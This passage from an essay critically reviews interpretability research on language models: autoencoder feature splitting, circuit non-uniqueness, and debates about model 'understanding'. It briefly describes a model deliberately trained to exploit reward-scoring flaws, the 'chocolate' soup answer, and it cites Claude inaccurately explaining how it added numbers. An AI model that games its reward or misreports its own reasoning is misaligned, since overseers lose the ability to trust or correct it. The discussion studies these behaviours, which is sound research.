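A graph could also mislead by dividing the computation into the wrong pieces. Leask and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that dictionaries of different sizes split concepts differently. A small dictionary might have a single Texas feature, while a larger one has separate features for Texan law, sport and cities. If so, the number of features in a graph partly depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose before training.

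Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption. A narrow feature can take over cases that a broader one should cover, leaving the broader one to represent something like "American cities except New York and Los Angeles", which is not a category one would expect the model to use. Someone who tested that feature only on Chicago and Dallas would label it "American cities", and the model would then seem not to recognise New York as one.

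Heap and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also produce features that look interpretable. A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives a different vector for each word, so a feature that responds only to "Dallas" is easy to find. A clear label for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model learned a concept during training.

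Vaidyanathan and colleagues summarise further doubts about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes built on them did worse than logistic regression, a simple and much older method. In another comparison, prompting and plain averages of activations worked better than autoencoders for steering models and detecting concepts.

Defenders have a reasonable answer to each criticism, but no answer eliminates the problem. Ameisen and colleagues respond to the criticism about feature splitting by accepting that concepts exist at several levels of detail and suggesting dictionaries with a hierarchy of features. Olah separates worries about faithfulness from worries about simplicity. If a dictionary splits one smooth concept into fifty small features but still captures the mechanism correctly, the graph will be accurate, though tedious to read. This argument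 helps only where researchers have established faithfulness some other way.

Interventions are the best answer to the result on random networks. A random network can't answer the Dallas prompt, so swapping its "Texas" feature for "California" wouldn't make it output "Sacramento". But this answer only covers features that have passed such a test, and for most features in a graph, the only evidence of what they represent is a label.

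Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as probes can test an existing hypothesis. They think finding the hypothesis is often the hardest part, and a probe can't help with that. If so, a dictionary can be worse than logistic regression at detecting preeclampsia and still be the better way to discover that preeclampsia is worth looking for.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report contrary results from their work on hospital notes. Directions built from autoencoder features changed the models' answers more than directions built from raw activations. When they trained a fresh autoencoder on a medical model, its directions for the 17 disease groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the old ones. But each direction averages over many features and hundreds of notes, so two autoencoders could agree on these averages and still share few individual features. Sainsbury and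 colleagues' study of health records had this problem of few shared features.

Training models to be simple in the first place may not avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that small circuits would be easier to extract. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the models' true computations.

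### The main cause of an answer

A path that a model really uses may still contribute little to its output. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model used several paths on almost every prompt they studied. For example, when Haiku completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan support "basketball", and so does a more general path from the word "sport" to the names of sports.

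Even if suppressing a path changes the answer, that path may not have been the largest. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the scoring systems used for training. One flaw was that recipes scored higher if they included chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for these flaws supported that answer only weakly, and features for herbs and other recipe topics contributed more. Yet inhibiting the weak path changed the answer to "vegetables".

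Removing a weak path can change the answer because the model outputs only the highest-scoring word. Suppose "chocolate" has a score of 10 and "vegetables" 9.5, and the weak path supplies 1 of the 10. Removing it leaves "chocolate" at 9, so the answer becomes "vegetables" even though 90% of the support for "chocolate" came from elsewhere. Contributions can also be negative. A late feature in Haiku lowers the score of "Austin" in places where "Austin" is the likely next word, so the positive contributions can add up to more than the final score.

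Conversely, a path may have contributed to an answer even if the model can still produce that answer without it. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on GPT-2 Small that used a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but when researchers suppressed one of them, later heads made up for the loss.

Queloz and Beckmann also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026), who searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all others switched off. They repeated the search twenty times, each time discouraging the use of connections from earlier circuits, and found several circuits that could each perform the task but had little overlap. They also found a working circuit when they excluded any one of the three connections that had at first seemed to form a common core.

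This result extends the problem of non-uniqueness from toy networks to a real model. It undermines claims to have found *the* circuit for a task, but it doesn't show that a model uses all these circuits every time, because a circuit that can do the task alone may contribute little when the rest of the model is running.

The swap from Texas to California likewise leaves open how much of Haiku's original answer came through Texas.

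### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify. The prompts were not a random sample. The published cases are successes, and even in those the researchers captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They describe the examples as existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating at least once.

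The figure of a quarter is weak evidence of how often Haiku forms intermediate concepts. When a graph is unreadable, the model may have used the same kind of mechanism and the transcoder missed it, or it may have done something quite different. In their work on rhyming poems, for example, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or Haiku may not have planned a rhyme.

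The sample is also biased towards mechanisms that suit the tools. Graphs work best when the interesting step isn't in the attention patterns and errors don't interrupt the traced path, so a collection of readable graphs will make models look simpler than they are. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature groups in advance to avoid fitting their explanation to the results, but that doesn't correct for the choice of prompts. The J-lens swaps on 50 two-hop prompts were better in this respect, because the researchers reported a success rate that included the failures.

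The same limit applies to searches for dangerous reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, suspicion should fall only modestly, because the methods could easily have missed a problem.

A way to look beyond single prompts is to examine the transcoder's fixed weights. Leaving attention aside, the weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the same for every prompt:

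$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t} \Big\rangle$$

This would in principle reveal every feature that can activate "Texas", not only those active on one prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found many strong weights that have no effect because they connect features that were never active together. The results became readable when they kept only features active in addition problems. They could then see, for instance, that features for adding 6 and 9 and for adding 7 and 8 both feed a feature for numbers ending in 5.

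Addition also provides some of the best evidence that circuits recur. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in Haiku and their small 18-layer model, though those in the small model were less precise. Queloz and Beckmann report a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026) in which Llama 3.1 8B used the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model in effect adds 8 and 6, then converts 14 to February.

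In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) state the broader hope as a universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They argue that understanding language models would be practically hopeless if the hypothesis were false, but this is only a reason to want it to be true. Arithmetic is also a favourable case because there are only a few good ways to add. How a model gets from symptoms to a diagnosis could depend much more on its training text.

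### From circuits to understanding

Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku performs "genuine two-step reasoning" on the Dallas prompt. The swap experiments support this if reasoning means computing an intermediate result and using it to get the answer. Some people use the word more strictly, for example to mean following a rule whatever the subject matter. Queloz and Beckmann cite studies of models that have a circuit for judging arguments by their logical form, which other circuits that respond to content can outweigh. These models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises sound absurd.

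Queloz and Beckmann think we can't avoid asking whether a model understands. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it. A mathematical description of the forward pass doesn't help, because it applies equally to good and bad answers.
2. The model's record doesn't settle the matter. A model could score 95% on a medical test by using shortcuts, and to judge it by similar past cases the doctor would have to know which cases are similar, which depends on the very disease she is trying to identify.
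3. She therefore needs to know whether the process behind this answer follows the real connections between causes, diseases and symptoms.
4. To find out, she would ask whether the answer would change if the causes did, whether it holds up in new cases, and whether it fits the model's other answers. Philosophers use these same questions to define understanding.
5. Anyone who separates trustworthy from untrustworthy answers in this way is using the concept of understanding, even if they avoid the word.

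Queloz and Beckmann then define understanding inside a model in terms of "sound circuitry", meaning features and connections that reliably produce correct answers because they match the relevant structure of a subject. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if such circuitry is present, the case activates it, the model applies it correctly, and it controls the answer. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and always limit it to some range of cases.

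These conditions can fail separately. In one study they cite, a transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan sometimes proposed impossible turns. The researchers who first studied it concluded that it had no accurate map of the city. Later work, to which Queloz and Beckmann contributed, recovered an accurate map from the model's activations and traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which failed on unusual routes.

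They call models "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of uneven quality produce each answer together. On this view, finding a crude rule of thumb doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding. To add 36 and 59, Haiku combines a rough estimate near 92 with the fact that the sum ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. The absence of a known good circuit also proves little, because another circuit may do the same job.

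Queloz and Beckmann claim more about the preeclampsia case than the evidence supports. They say that a model relying on superficial statistics would go straight from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances", whereas Haiku goes through preeclampsia. But a feature for a familiar cluster of symptoms could lie on the same path. They do say that this graph can justify trust only in the same type of diagnosis in the same type of case.

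### The deflationary reply

Queloz and Beckmann call people "deflationists" if they hold that language models never understand anything and that statistical or mathematical terms describe them adequately. A careful deflationist can accept all the experimental results and still reject the word "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann themselves define understanding in terms of features, connections, reliability and control, none of which requires a mind. A doctor using a model could ask whether a dependable mechanism produced its answer, and for which patients that mechanism stays dependable. People ask such questions about blood-pressure monitors without supposing that the monitors understand blood pressure.

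The word "understanding" can also lead people to assume things that are often false of models. We expect a person who can explain a rule to be able to follow it. Queloz and Beckmann describe a test in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line ending in "soft" to rhyme with "out", and then correctly said the two words don't rhyme. Similarly, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, which isn't how it got the answer. A doctor who hears that a model understands preeclampsia may expect its explanation, its choice of treatment and its warnings to be equally good.

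A deflationist can also explain why the circuit's connections match medical knowledge. Medical texts mention diseases alongside their symptoms, so a network that learns to predict those texts will acquire similar connections. The path from preeclampsia to protein in the urine could then reflect how doctors write about the disease, and the model need not understand what the disease does to the body.

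Queloz and Beckmann would reply that the source of the connections doesn't matter if they match the subject and the model uses them correctly in new cases. People learn much of their medicine from books too. They answer the complaint about the word by saying that the debate was always about these distinctions and their link to trust, so a deflationist who keeps them has conceded the point.

That answer rebuts the claim that all of a model's processing is equally superficial. It is less convincing against someone who accepts the distinctions but wants a new name for them, because Queloz and Beckmann themselves want to drop several assumptions that the word "understanding" carries. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether people who hear the word will remember the restrictions. A study of how doctors use models after hearing such descriptions would be better evidence on that than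 another attribution graph.
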